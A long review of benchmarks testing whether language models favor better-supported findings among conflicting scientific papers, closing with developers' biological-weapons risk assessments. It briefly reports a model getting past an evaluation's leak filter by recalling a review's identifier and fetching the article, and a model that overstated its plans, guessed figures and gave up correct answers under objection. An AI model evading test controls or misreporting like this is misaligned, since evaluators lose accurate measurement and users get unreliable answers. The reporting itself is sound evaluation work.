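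### No repeat with newer models

Neither FutureHouse nor anyone else appears to have published a repeat of the ContraCrow review with newer models. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (August 2026) reported that agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases, but a list of the errors they found doesn't show how often they raise false alarms. The only blind comparison between ContraCrow and experts covered 30 claims and used models from 2024. Those models are so far behind current ones that the 60.4% figure is a poor guide to what a new version would achieve.

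Repeating the tests would be cheap, since the experts' pay came to only a few thousand dollars in all. They earned $12 per claim in the first test and apparently $20 in the second, plus a $200 bonus for finishing on time. Skarlinski and colleagues have also released the claims and every expert's answers. Running a current model on the same 30 claims would show whether its verdicts now match the experts' as often as the experts' match each other. Testing whether the model can also identify the sounder of two conflicting papers would require new verdicts from experts who are allowed to judge the quality of the evidence.

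## Controlled experiments on whether models follow the better-supported finding

The expert reviews could not show whether ContraCrow favors the sounder of two conflicting papers, because nobody recorded which one was sounder. Researchers have avoided this problem in other tests by choosing the evidence themselves, so that they know the best-supported answer in advance. They have used logic puzzles written as laboratory reports, real experimental results, and web pages that give opposite health advice. In all of these tests, the models received the evidence in the prompt and did not have to find it.

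### Laboratory records that cannot all be right

In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome begin with a small example. Laboratories A, B and C repeat some of one another's experiments under identical conditions, so the true effect of a shared experiment is the same in both laboratories. But a copying accident may have flipped a laboratory's records, turning every increase into a decrease and vice versa. The task is to work out which laboratories have flipped records.

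A and B report the same direction on one shared experiment, so either both have flipped records or neither does. B and C agree on another experiment, so the same is true of them. A and C should therefore match as well, but they report opposite directions on a third experiment, which means that exactly one of them has flipped records. If 0 stands for unchanged records, 1 for flipped records, and ⊕ ("exclusive or", or XOR) gives 0 when two values match and 1 when they differ, the constraints are:

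A ⊕ B = 0, B ⊕ C = 0, A ⊕ C = 1

No answer satisfies all three constraints, so the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. Six of the eight possible answers tie for best because they satisfy two constraints, while the other two satisfy none.

The full test has 12 laboratories and 22 shared experiments. The prompt also states whether each of two laboratories has flipped records, and these two facts and the 22 experiments make 24 constraints. The team scored all 4,096 possible answers to each of its 48 puzzles to make sure that exactly one answer satisfied 23 constraints, one other satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21. A model had to label all 12 laboratories correctly to get credit.

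The team then wrote each puzzle as 44 short reports, two per experiment, in two versions. In one version, for example, two laboratories both report that the activity of the immune gene CXCL10 fell after cells received poly(I:C), a synthetic imitation of viral RNA. Biologists would expect a rise, so a reader might suspect that both laboratories have flipped records. In the other version, both report a rise. The logical constraint is the same because the laboratories agree in both versions. By reversing selected pairs of reports, the team made the rival answer fit expected biology much better than the best-supported answer in one version (by 15 to 21 reports) and about equally well in the other.

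| Version of the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol, best-supported answer | Claude Opus 5, best-supported answer | Claude Opus 5, rival answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints listed directly | 90% | 96% | 2% |
| Prose that favors expected biology | 65% | 27% | 71% |
| Neutral prose | 77% | 79% | 2% |
| Favoring prose, with a request to formalize | 88% | 44% | 56% |
| The same, plus a note that experiments were paired | 85% | 92% | 8% |

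Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could usually solve the puzzle when the prompt listed the constraints. Claude Opus 5 usually chose the rival answer when the prose favored expected biology, but almost never did when the prose was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better with neutral prose, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Both models scored 12 to 17 percentage points lower when the puzzle was written as neutral prose, in which biology favored neither answer, than when its constraints were listed. To recover the constraints from prose, a model has to notice that two differently worded reports, perhaps far apart in a list of 44, describe the same experiment.

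The last two rows of the table show how much this step matters. The team asked the models to look for a formal version of the problem before answering, then added one sentence saying that two laboratories had independently performed each experiment. This raised Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 92%, even though the sentence did not reveal which reports belonged together. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, which already scored 88%. Claude Opus 5 could evidently solve the puzzle from prose, but without the hint it seems often not to have paired the reports. This is an inference from final answers, since the team did not observe how either model set up the problem.

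The team also tested four other models. Claude Sonnet 5 never found the best-supported answer when the prose favored the expected biology, but found it 69% of the time when the prose was neutral. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 31% to 79%. The effect was smaller on average in OpenAI's models, but GPT-5.6 Terra chose the biologically expected rival answer in 71% of cases, the same rate as Claude Opus 5. The two companies' models therefore differ in degree, and three models from each are too few to generalize from.

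The rival is the wrong answer to the puzzle because the prompt allows for one faulty constraint and the rival breaks two. But choosing it is not necessarily bad science, since a biologist might reasonably accept one more unexplained disagreement if doing so brought 15 to 21 more reports into line with established biology. The team likewise says that it does not regard satisfying more constraints as inherently more scientifically correct. The experiment is better evidence that a model's expectations can outweigh the record than that it is wrong for them to do so.

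GPT-5.6 Sol also supplied the expected directions, with no independent check. It helped write the experiment descriptions too, which may have made them easier for it to read.

The team switched off search, tools and memory. Given the right constraints, an agent that can run code could solve the puzzle almost instantly by scoring all 4,096 answers. It would still have to decide which reports to compare, as ContraCrow must do with every passage it retrieves.

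### Predicting the result of a real experiment

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses real experimental results, unlike the laboratory puzzles, which use invented ones. The team is at Edison Scientific and includes several of the people who built LitQA3. In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model receives a hypothesis and up to 16 related experimental results, then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a real measurement that the model does not see.

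The hypotheses come from three kinds of research: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need in order to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. One hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in a stomach cancer cell line. The evidence includes a decrease in a lung cell line and an increase of similar size in a skin cell line. These two results are a contextual divergence, and the model has to judge which one better predicts the effect in the stomach cancer cells. The hidden measurement showed an increase.

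EDB-Bio tests how well a model weighs mixed evidence, which is only part of deciding between two contradictory papers. A hypothesis also counts as "not supported" if the hidden experiment found no clear effect. Such cases make up about two thirds of the unsupported hypotheses about drugs and 85% of those in the other two fields, so most unsupported hypotheses are unconfirmed rather than contradicted.

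Igoe and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is supported and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is supported and 0.64 if it isn't. If forecasts of 80% are right 80% of the time, they average 0.16. Half of the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are supported, and a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always says 50% scores 0.25.

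| Forecaster | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score | Brier score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, untrained on the task | 0.661 | 0.334 | 0.232 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses fairly well. Claude Opus 5 gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about 75% of the time. But both models had slightly worse Brier scores than a constant 50% forecast.

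The main problem was that both models considerably underestimated how often hypotheses came true. When Igoe and colleagues used known outcomes to rescale each model's probabilities, without changing the ranking, both models comfortably beat the constant forecast (last column of the table). A user with a new kind of experiment would have no known outcomes to rescale with.

Low probabilities may be more sensible than these scores suggest. In the underlying data, only about 9% of measurements of drug effects are significant, and cells need the gene in about 10% of pairings of a gene and a cell line. Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be supported, which penalizes a model that has learned how rarely such effects occur. On genetic associations, where published results are mostly positive, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202 and did beat the constant forecast. But telling the models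 to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their rankings worse, so these base rates probably don't explain everything.

### How far each result moves a forecast

EDB-Bio also measures how much a model changes its forecast after each new result. Percentage points are a poor unit for this, because going from 50% to 60% takes much weaker evidence than going from 89% to 99%. Igoe and colleagues use the weight of evidence, which compares the odds before and after:

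weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

The unit for weight of evidence is the deciban. If a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, and the weight of evidence is 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 decibans. A move from 80% to about 94% raises the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, which is also about 6 decibans. Base rates matter too, because a model that starts from 9% rather than 50% begins about 10 decibans lower.

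On average, every model raised the probability of a hypothesis when given evidence for it and lowered it when given evidence against it, but every model also tended to overreact. Igoe and colleagues compared the size of the updates with how often the hypotheses later proved true, and summarized the match as a slope. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. At a slope of 0.5, a model that went from 50% to 80% should have stopped at about 67%.

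Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, had a slope of 0.13 when it answered without written reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes closer to 1, but still below it. Random variation in the stated probabilities makes the overreaction look somewhat larger than it is, because a model that gives slightly different answers each time appears to be reacting to evidence when it isn't.

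Claude Opus 5 made large updates, but after 16 results it had moved an average of only 1.4 decibans toward the truth, equivalent to going from 50% to 58%. Many of its updates must have canceled each other out. Even an ideal forecaster would often have remained uncertain, because some of the results were deliberately irrelevant and some of the evidence was weak.

Igoe and colleagues also had biologists rank the types of evidence by relevance. Judged by this ranking, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight in the drug experiments to genome-wide summaries of a drug's effects and too little to measurements of the gene in question. The team acknowledges that some disagreements between models and experts may reflect flaws in the ranking.

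### Order and balance

The order of two papers in a model's input should not affect how the model weighs them. To test this, Igoe and colleagues placed the same persuasive result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten results and kept everything else the same. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear preference for any position. Claude Opus 5 gave the result 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, a difference of less than two percentage points for a forecast near 50%. One of the team's own trained models showed the largest effect, about one deciban in favor of the first position.

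Another test comes closer to a direct contradiction. The team took a real supporting result and made an artificial copy with the effect reversed, for example a decrease instead of an equally large increase. It showed the model each result alone, then both together. If a model weighs evidence consistently, its response to the pair should equal the sum of its responses to each result alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.26 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55, and Qwen3 by 7.54 when it answered without reasoning. These results suggest that frontier models can weigh evenly matched findings quite consistently. The test did not measure whether they can identify the better of two unequal findings.

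### What training changed

Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 96,000 of these forecasting problems to produce a family of models called Ibis0. Two versions generate a probability as text, and one of them generates written reasoning first. Both were trained with a reward that is highest when the Brier score is lowest. The third version is a classifier that outputs the probability as a number.

All three beat the constant forecast in every field, and their rankings were better than Qwen3's. The version that answers without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, so its updates were close to the right size. The classifier had the best Brier score and the best ranking of any model, but its slope was only 0.41 and it had the largest bias toward the first position. A model can therefore forecast well overall and still respond badly to individual pieces of evidence.

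Some of the classifier's advantage came from prior knowledge of the subject rather than from the evidence provided. On genetic associations, it gave the correct outcome an average probability of 73% without any results, and providing 16 results raised that by only five percentage points. More than half of the hidden measurements in that field had appeared in the training data as evidence for other hypotheses. Removing these measurements barely changed the scores, so memorization probably explains little of the gain.

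Training helped much less with unfamiliar material. Classifiers trained on two fields and tested on the third kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in calibration, but essentially none of the improvement in separating supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. On genetic associations, the classifier trained on the other two fields scored 0.299, worse than always answering 50%. Teaching a model to state sensible probabilities seems easier than teaching it to recognize good evidence in a field it hasn't seen.

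### Health questions with two opposing web pages

*HealthContradict* gives models whole documents instead of short results. It has 920 pairs of web pages about 81 health questions, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. One page in each pair supports the answer that experts drew from scientific evidence, and the other supports the opposite answer. The models had to answer yes or no under five conditions: with no page, with only the correct page, with only the incorrect page, and with both pages in each of the two orders.

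The table shows the accuracy of two OpenAI models and of Meditron3-8B, a small open model trained on medical text.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 mini | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect page only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 60.8% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 78.8% | 79.8% |

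When given both pages, GPT-4o usually answered correctly, but its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points when the incorrect page came first. The order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B. These scores are less impressive than they look because the correct answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would do nearly as well as GPT-4o did without any pages.

The results with only the incorrect page are hard to interpret as failures of judgment. *HealthContradict* prompted the models to answer from the material provided, so a model that repeated a false claim was following instructions. It used the same prompt with the paired pages and did not ask the models which page had better support.

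Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, repeated the test with six small open models. When given both pages, the models averaged 82.5% accuracy with the correct page first and 71.4% with it second. Reversing the order changed 11% to 25% of answers, depending on the model. All six did better with the correct page first, whereas in the original study one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did slightly better with it second.

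The models' confidence was a poor indicator of these errors. When given only the incorrect page, their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 46 percentage points, compared with 6 when given only the correct page. Adding a correct page in front of an incorrect one made four of the six models more confident, despite the conflict. Han and colleagues suggest that confidence often depends on which page dominates the answer rather than on whether the pages disagree.

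They also trained a program to predict when a model would be confidently wrong, so that the model could decline to answer. When the incorrect page came first and the models answered only about a quarter of the questions, using the program made their answers more accurate by an average of 14 percentage points than relying on confidence alone. But the program worked best when it was trained and tested on the same arrangement of pages. A version trained on other arrangements was worse at spotting errors than the models' own confidence. In real use, nobody would know which page was correct, so nobody would know which arrangement applied.

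The order effects here are much larger than those in EDB-Bio, probably for several reasons. The web pages average more than 2,300 words, while EDB-Bio's results are short and structured. The small open models had to answer without written reasoning, and reasoning reduced the bias toward the first position in EDB-Bio. GPT-4o and the open models are also weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Neither study tested models that strong on these pages, so the 13-point drop is probably a poor guide to how current models would do.

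### From supplied evidence to a literature search

Models can often reach the better-supported answer when given the relevant evidence, but in these experiments their answers also changed for reasons unrelated to the strength of that evidence. Adding one sentence about paired experiments more than doubled Claude Opus 5's success on the puzzles, and reversing the order of two web pages changed up to a quarter of some models' answers. These effects vary so much between models that no single figure applies to all of them.

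None of the experiments measures how often a literature agent would favor the better-supported finding in biology. Each defines the correct answer differently, as the one that satisfies the most constraints, matches the result of one hidden measurement, or agrees with an expert's verdict. Only HealthContradict uses complete opposing documents, but these are web pages for the general public and rarely give the details needed to compare two studies, such as sample sizes and controls. EDB-Bio supplies real data in a standard format, so a model never has to recognize a badly designed study.

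The agent's search would also affect the result. Suppose it finds both sides of a dispute half the time, only the better-supported side 30% of the time, and only the weaker side 20% of the time. If it then answered as accurately as GPT-4.1 mini did on the web pages, averaged over the two orders, it would be right about 78% of the time:

(0.5 × 81%) + (0.3 × 95.5%) + (0.2 × 42.3%) = 78%

If the search instead found only the better-supported side 10% of the time and only the weaker side 40% of the time, the figure would fall to 67%, with no change in the model's judgment. These search rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones for published biology disputes. PaperQA2 favors heavily cited papers, which could raise or lower the figure depending on whether the better-supported study is also cited more.

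Unlike the models in these experiments, a real agent could look for a third study, read the methods of both papers, or check whether anyone had repeated the work. But it could also lose relevant details while summarizing, as PaperQA2 sometimes did. A test of the whole process would need real disputes in which experts had already judged the evidence, and the agent would have to find the papers itself.

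## Comparison with expert verdicts

A systematic review can supply an expert verdict on real studies that disagree, because the reviewers judge how well each study was done before they write a conclusion. Most of the tests below use reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit organization with more than 30,000 volunteer clinician authors.

A good review does more than count the papers on each side. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three trials of CPR by untrained bystanders, which compared continuous chest compressions with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. None found a significant difference in survival, so a simple count would have treated all three as evidence of "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the results, survival was 21% higher with continuous compressions (95% confidence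 interval 1% to 46%).

Reviews are an imperfect answer key. They can become outdated, although Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* that Cochrane re-examines the literature every two years and that most conclusions stay the same. Of the 9,531 Cochrane reviews they collected, 424 had been withdrawn. Review teams can also reach different conclusions if they include different studies, but a benchmark built on one review counts only that team's conclusion as correct.

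Some reviews reach no verdict, such as one Polzak's team describes on a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with HIV and a fungal infection. One study found no significant difference between early and delayed HIV treatment, and another found a higher risk with early treatment. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few cases and the people diagnosing the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received. Such a question can test whether a model notices that the evidence is weak, but not whether it picks the sounder study.

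### Explaining why experts rejected a study

Reviewers also record which studies they excluded and why. Laurent and colleagues used these records for the source-quality task in LABBench2, their benchmark of biology research tasks. The task has 150 questions from 100 open-access reviews. Each question names a study and a research question, states that a panel of experts found the study inappropriate as evidence, and asks, "What was their justification for excluding this study?"

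Gemini 3 Pro scored 90.0%, the highest of the five models on the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues maintain. This is evidence that models can explain why a study was rejected, but not that they would have doubted it unprompted, because the question reveals that something is wrong with the study. A model that would otherwise have accepted the study can still answer correctly by looking for its most obvious flaw. The test also contains no studies that the experts accepted, so a model that finds fault with every paper would not lose points.

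Laurent and colleagues chose an open-ended question, which avoids pointing the model to a particular checklist, because real studies often have flaws that no checklist anticipates. However, they also made sure that an expert could answer each question from the research question and the study's design alone, which probably rules out flaws that only appear in the data. Reviews also exclude some studies for reasons that have little to do with quality. For example, a review of a drug for adults might exclude an excellent trial in children. A harder test would mix included and excluded studies from the same reviews and have the model sort them.

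### Reaching a review's conclusion from its own studies

Polzak and colleagues gave models the studies behind a review without revealing what the reviewers had decided. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the full text of the relevant studies where it is openly available, and abstracts otherwise. It then chooses one of five answers:

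- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect (the reviewers analyzed the data but could not reach a conclusion)
- insufficient data (no study had the data needed for an analysis)

The best of 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Clinicians working under a time limit did better than any model, but their best score was still below 75%. That score is a fairer target for models than 100%, because the original reviewers had far longer to study the evidence (a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average).

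Models were most accurate when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and least accurate when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely answered. In the HIV example, a model answered "higher" after writing that only one of the two studies found a higher risk. Accuracy was also lower when the reviewers were less certain of the evidence. Prompting models to grade each study by its design did not solve the problem, and it cut DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

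Some errors are statistical mistakes rather than overconfidence in a weak study. In the CPR example, a model failed to combine the results of the three trials and answered "no difference" because each trial had found none.

DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. The comparison is partly circular, which weakens it as evidence that conflicting studies make models less accurate. The team judged whether each study agreed with the review by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. If the model misread a study, the study could count as disagreeing, and the model would probably misread it again in the main test.

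The study's first version, by Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), concluded that models lack human experts' skepticism toward weak findings. It included no clinicians, so the only experts in the comparison were the reviewers who had supplied the answers. The later clinician results support a human advantage overall, but a weak study might also mislead a hurried clinician. The models tested are well behind current ones, so 62.4% is a poor estimate of what today's best models would score.

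### Finding the consensus on laboratory claims

ProClaim-eval covers laboratory biology and requires the system to search for evidence. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the ProClaim-eval claims from databases whose curators read the literature and record what it supports. One claim is that the protein CSK directly activates the protein SRC. The correct verdict is "refute" because CSK is known to switch SRC off.

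An earlier version had 419 claims about interactions between proteins, and a system had to answer "support", "refute" or "uncertain" for each. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports how often several systems, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same answer as the curators.

| System | Search | Agreement with curators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar | Semantic Scholar | 43% |
| Single-prompt verifier | PubMed and Semantic Scholar | 51% |
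| Single-prompt verifier | EMBL's search tool | 66% |
| ProClaim | PubMed and Semantic Scholar | 75% |
| ProClaim | EMBL's search tool | 80% |

OpenScholar is a literature agent designed to write cited summaries. ProClaim, built by Ai's team, keeps a running record of relevant facts and searches again until a separate program classifies the evidence as sufficient. Better search alone raised the simple verifier's score by 15 points and ProClaim's by five. These scores combine all three verdicts, so they do not measure how often a system correctly labeled the evidence insufficient.

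The current version has 718 claims, including some from astronomy and nuclear physics. Every claim is now labeled "support" or "refute". A system can still answer "uncertain", but this counts as declining to answer and never as correct. The table covers the 531 biology claims. SIGNOR records which proteins switch others on or off, ConnectomeDB which signaling molecules bind which receptors, and ExTRI which proteins control which genes. The last two columns are averages weighted by the number of claims.

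| System | SIGNOR | ConnectomeDB | ExTRI | All biology claims | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 83% | 74% | 82% | 78% | 6% |
| Codex | 86% | 74% | 79% | 77% | 5% |
| ProClaim | 80% | 78% | 72% | 77% | 8% |
| PaperQA2 | 71% | 70% | 79% | 72% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 63% | 53% | 21% | 47% | 35% |
| OpenScholar | 36% | 50% | 22% | 41% | 47% |

Always answering "support" would score 51%. (The model without search did so badly on ExTRI partly because the team had removed claims that a model could answer correctly from memory.)

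PaperQA2's 72% is the closest result here to a modern test of the system underneath ContraCrow. PaperQA2 ran on a much newer model than in 2024, though Ai's team replaced its paper collection with their own search tools and open-access papers. It was right about 80% of the time when it gave a verdict. Claude Code and Codex, general-purpose agents best known for programming, scored about five points higher overall. Ai and colleagues report that ProClaim significantly outperformed both agents across the whole benchmark, but its lead came from the astronomy and physics claims, and the three were practically tied on biology.

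Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "refute" too often when it had little evidence, because it treated a failure to find support as evidence against the claim. On the SIGNOR and ConnectomeDB claims, it agreed with the curators 60% of the time when given one abstract that experts had cited, and 52% when given five abstracts from a simple search. It made the same mistake in both cases. An agent that does this while looking for contradictions will report a conflict where the literature has no evidence either way. ContraCrow largely avoided this mistake in the small test with statements that nobody had studied.

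Ai and colleagues also tested whether models judge better from short extracted facts than from the papers themselves. On a sample of 200 claims from all fields, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the curators 77% of the time when it read facts labeled as supporting, opposing or neutral, 70% when it read the full text (where available), and 65% when it read abstracts. This gives some support to PaperQA2's approach of summarizing passages before answering, although summaries can lose details.

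The labels make ProClaim-eval a weak test of adjudication, however. An ExTRI claim counts as supported if at least five papers agree on the direction of the effect, and as refuted only if every sentence the curators collected negates it. This excludes most evenly balanced disputes. Some of the refuted SIGNOR claims are true interactions with the direction reversed, much like the false statements in ContraDetect. The 121 refuted ConnectomeDB claims are interactions from the database's 2020 release that its curators later rejected, some perhaps for lack of good evidence rather than because of contrary evidence. Expert verdicts also change, so a system graded against the 2020 release would have lost points for doubting those interactions.

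### Writing a conclusion from an open search

SciConBench gives an agent only a question, and the agent must find the studies, weigh them and write a paragraph-long conclusion. Jung and colleagues turned the objectives of Cochrane reviews into questions and used the reviewers' conclusions as the reference answers. The benchmark had 9,214 questions by October 2026.

Cochrane's reviews are online, so an agent could look up the answer. To prevent this, the team filters everything the agent's search and browsing tools return, a set-up it calls a "clean room". The filter removes search results from Cochrane's site, results whose titles contain "Cochrane" or a review's title, and results published after the review. This last rule also reduces the problem of aging, because the agent sees mostly evidence that was available to the reviewers. When the agent opens a web page, the filter blocks any text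 that mentions Cochrane or the review's title.

In a manual check of 150 tool outputs, the filter caught every source review, though some indirect leaks remained, such as news coverage of a review. During testing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro also bypassed the filter by recalling a review's identifier from memory and using it to fetch the article through Europe PMC's data interface. The team has since blocked that route.

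To score a conclusion, a language model breaks it into single facts and another compares them with the review. Factual precision rewards facts that the review supports and adds a penalty for contradictions:

factual precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

Suppose an agent writes ten facts, and the review supports six, contradicts one and does not address three. The agent's factual precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Factual recall is the share of the reviewers' concluding facts that the agent covers. If the agent covers half, its factual F1 is about 0.52.

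The first tests used 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best factual F1 in the clean room, 0.337. It scored 0.508 without the filter, so about a third of its unfiltered score apparently depended on finding the review or material based on it. GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.411 in the clean room. Princeton University's *SciConBench* dashboard adds newly published reviews each month and tests the latest model from each of seven leading labs, so the 0.411 figure is likely to be outdated soon.

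The model's F1 of 0.411 measures how closely its statements match the review's, not the share that are correct. A true statement lowers the score if the review doesn't mention it. The reviewers' own conclusions score 0.95, but they are also the reference, so a second team of experts working from scratch would probably score well below that. The grading is also uncertain. Two doctors who checked whether a review supported, contradicted or did not address a fact agreed 69% of the time (kappa 0.52), and the AI grader agreed with each of them about as often.

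Jung and colleagues also report that between 45% and 84% of conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. A conclusion can contain dozens of facts, so these percentages may be high even if few individual facts contradict the review. For example, if each conclusion had 24 facts and each fact had an independent 3% chance of contradicting the review, about 52% of conclusions would contain a contradiction.

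The errors are still serious. Models reversed the effects of treatments, invented effect sizes and described "very uncertain" evidence as firm. The team read 20 agent logs and found errors in weighing or summarizing the evidence in 18 and in finding or selecting sources in six. The sample is small, but the finding fits the MedEvidence result that models overstate weak evidence even when given the right studies.

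### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the system receives | Answer required | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source quality | A named study and the experts' decision to exclude it | A written reason | 90% |
| ProClaim-eval (biology) | A claim | Support or refute | 78% |
| MedEvidence | A question and the studies | One of five options | 62% |
| SciConBench | A question | A paragraph | F1 of 0.411 |

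Research teams tested different models, which explains only part of the spread in scores. Gemini 3 Pro had the best source-quality score, 90.0%, but its factual F1 on SciConBench was only 0.194 in the clean room. The scales differ, but a gap that large within one model must come mostly from the tasks and the scoring.

Telling the model the verdict removes the hardest decision from the source-quality task. Having fewer possible answers also makes a task easier, since random guessing between "support" and "refute" would be right half the time on ProClaim-eval, compared with one time in five on MedEvidence. On MedEvidence, answering "higher" when the evidence is too weak to tell is always wrong. The current ProClaim-eval can't reveal that error because "uncertain" is never the right answer for its claims. Writing a conclusion is harder still, because the model has to get the patients, outcome,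 effect size and certainty right, and leave out anything the reviewers did not address.

The effect of having to search for papers varies. It clearly affected the earlier ProClaim-eval results, where a single paper about two proteins may settle a question. In the SciConBench logs, most failures came after the agent had found its sources. This may be because a clinical review covers many trials and several outcomes, so the agent still has most of its work to do after finding the right papers.

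Three of these four tests are clinical, and medical researchers broadly agree on how to rank study designs. The MedEvidence prompt that asked models to grade the evidence ranked reviews of randomized trials highest, followed by single randomized trials, studies that follow groups of patients without assigning treatment, individual case reports, and expert opinion. Laboratory biology has no comparable ranking. If deleting a gene slows tumor growth in mice but speeds it up in a human cell line, which result is better evidence depends on the question, the quality of the reagents, and how closely each experimental model resembles the disease.

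An agent judging the dispute over LEF1 and colorectal cancer, for example, would have no agreed scale for comparing the studies' methods. Models that do poorly with weak evidence in medicine will probably do at least as poorly here. The higher scores on ProClaim-eval are not good evidence against this, because most of its claims are settled and the correct answer is always one of two options.

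## What the evidence shows about judgment relevant to biological weapons

Judging which of several conflicting papers to trust matters for biological weapons risk because the knowledge a weapon-maker would need is spread across many papers, some of them wrong, incomplete, or true only under conditions they barely mention. Specialists learn which results to trust by repeating experiments and hearing about other laboratories' failures. Someone without that background may read the same papers and not know which to follow. An AI system that supplied the missing judgment would remove one of the barriers to misuse.

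Nobody appears to have published a test of whether literature agents can tell which of two conflicting papers on a dangerous topic is sounder, and there are good reasons not to publish one. The public evidence is indirect and comes mainly from developers' risk assessments and from trials in which novices did harmless biology tasks with and without AI.

### Literature tasks in risk assessments

Meta used LitQA2 when it assessed Code World Model, a fairly small model for writing and reasoning about computer code. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares the model with three others that anyone can download. Each model answered 199 LitQA2 questions, first from memory and then with PaperQA2, a tool it could call up to five times.

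Access to PaperQA2 raised scores dramatically, according to the report, which plots the results but does not list the numbers. LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench task in the assessment on which the models did not score below human experts. Even with PaperQA2, Code World Model did only about as well as Qwen3-Coder, and on the other biology tests it generally did no better than the comparison models. Meta concluded that releasing Code World Model was unlikely to add to the risk from models already available, and placed it within the "moderate" risk threshold of its safety framework.

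That conclusion is only about whether the new model makes things worse, so Meta would have reached it whether all four models were harmless or all four were dangerous. LitQA2 also adds little support for it, because the models only had to look up settled answers in a tool that already held the right papers. According to the report, high-quality tools may hide differences between models. PaperQA2 does much of the reading itself, so a weak model that uses it can look nearly as good as a strong one.

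Two other tests in Meta's assessment come closer to measuring judgment. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistakes that would make a laboratory protocol fail and ignore harmless changes. The best of the four models scored 25% and Code World Model scored 18%. On a test of practical troubleshooting in virology, the best model scored 41% and Code World Model 24%, compared with 22% for human experts. Both tasks take judgment, but neither requires a model to decide which of two papers to trust.

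Other developers have also used parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues note that OpenAI wrote its own version of the benchmark's protocol questions, without answer options, to make them harder. Scores on those questions have the same limit as BioLP-Bench scores, because the model is told that the protocol contains an error, which someone reading the literature would first have to suspect.

### What expert reviewers say about models' judgment

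Anthropic has experts try to develop harmful plans with its models under controlled conditions, an exercise called red teaming. The experts' remarks are the most direct published evidence of how good models' judgment is on dangerous topics.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic applies two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop new ones. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold. It does not treat the model as having reached the higher one, partly because the model shows poor strategic judgment and poor technical calibration, and makes mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would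 catch.

The reviewers thought much better of the model's ability to review and synthesize literature, which they described as very reliable. The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for helpfulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields.

The model's plans were too optimistic. It described real obstacles as no problem, then readily reversed itself when users objected. Some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. The model's reliability depends on the quality of the objections, because a mistaken one might make it abandon a correct answer.

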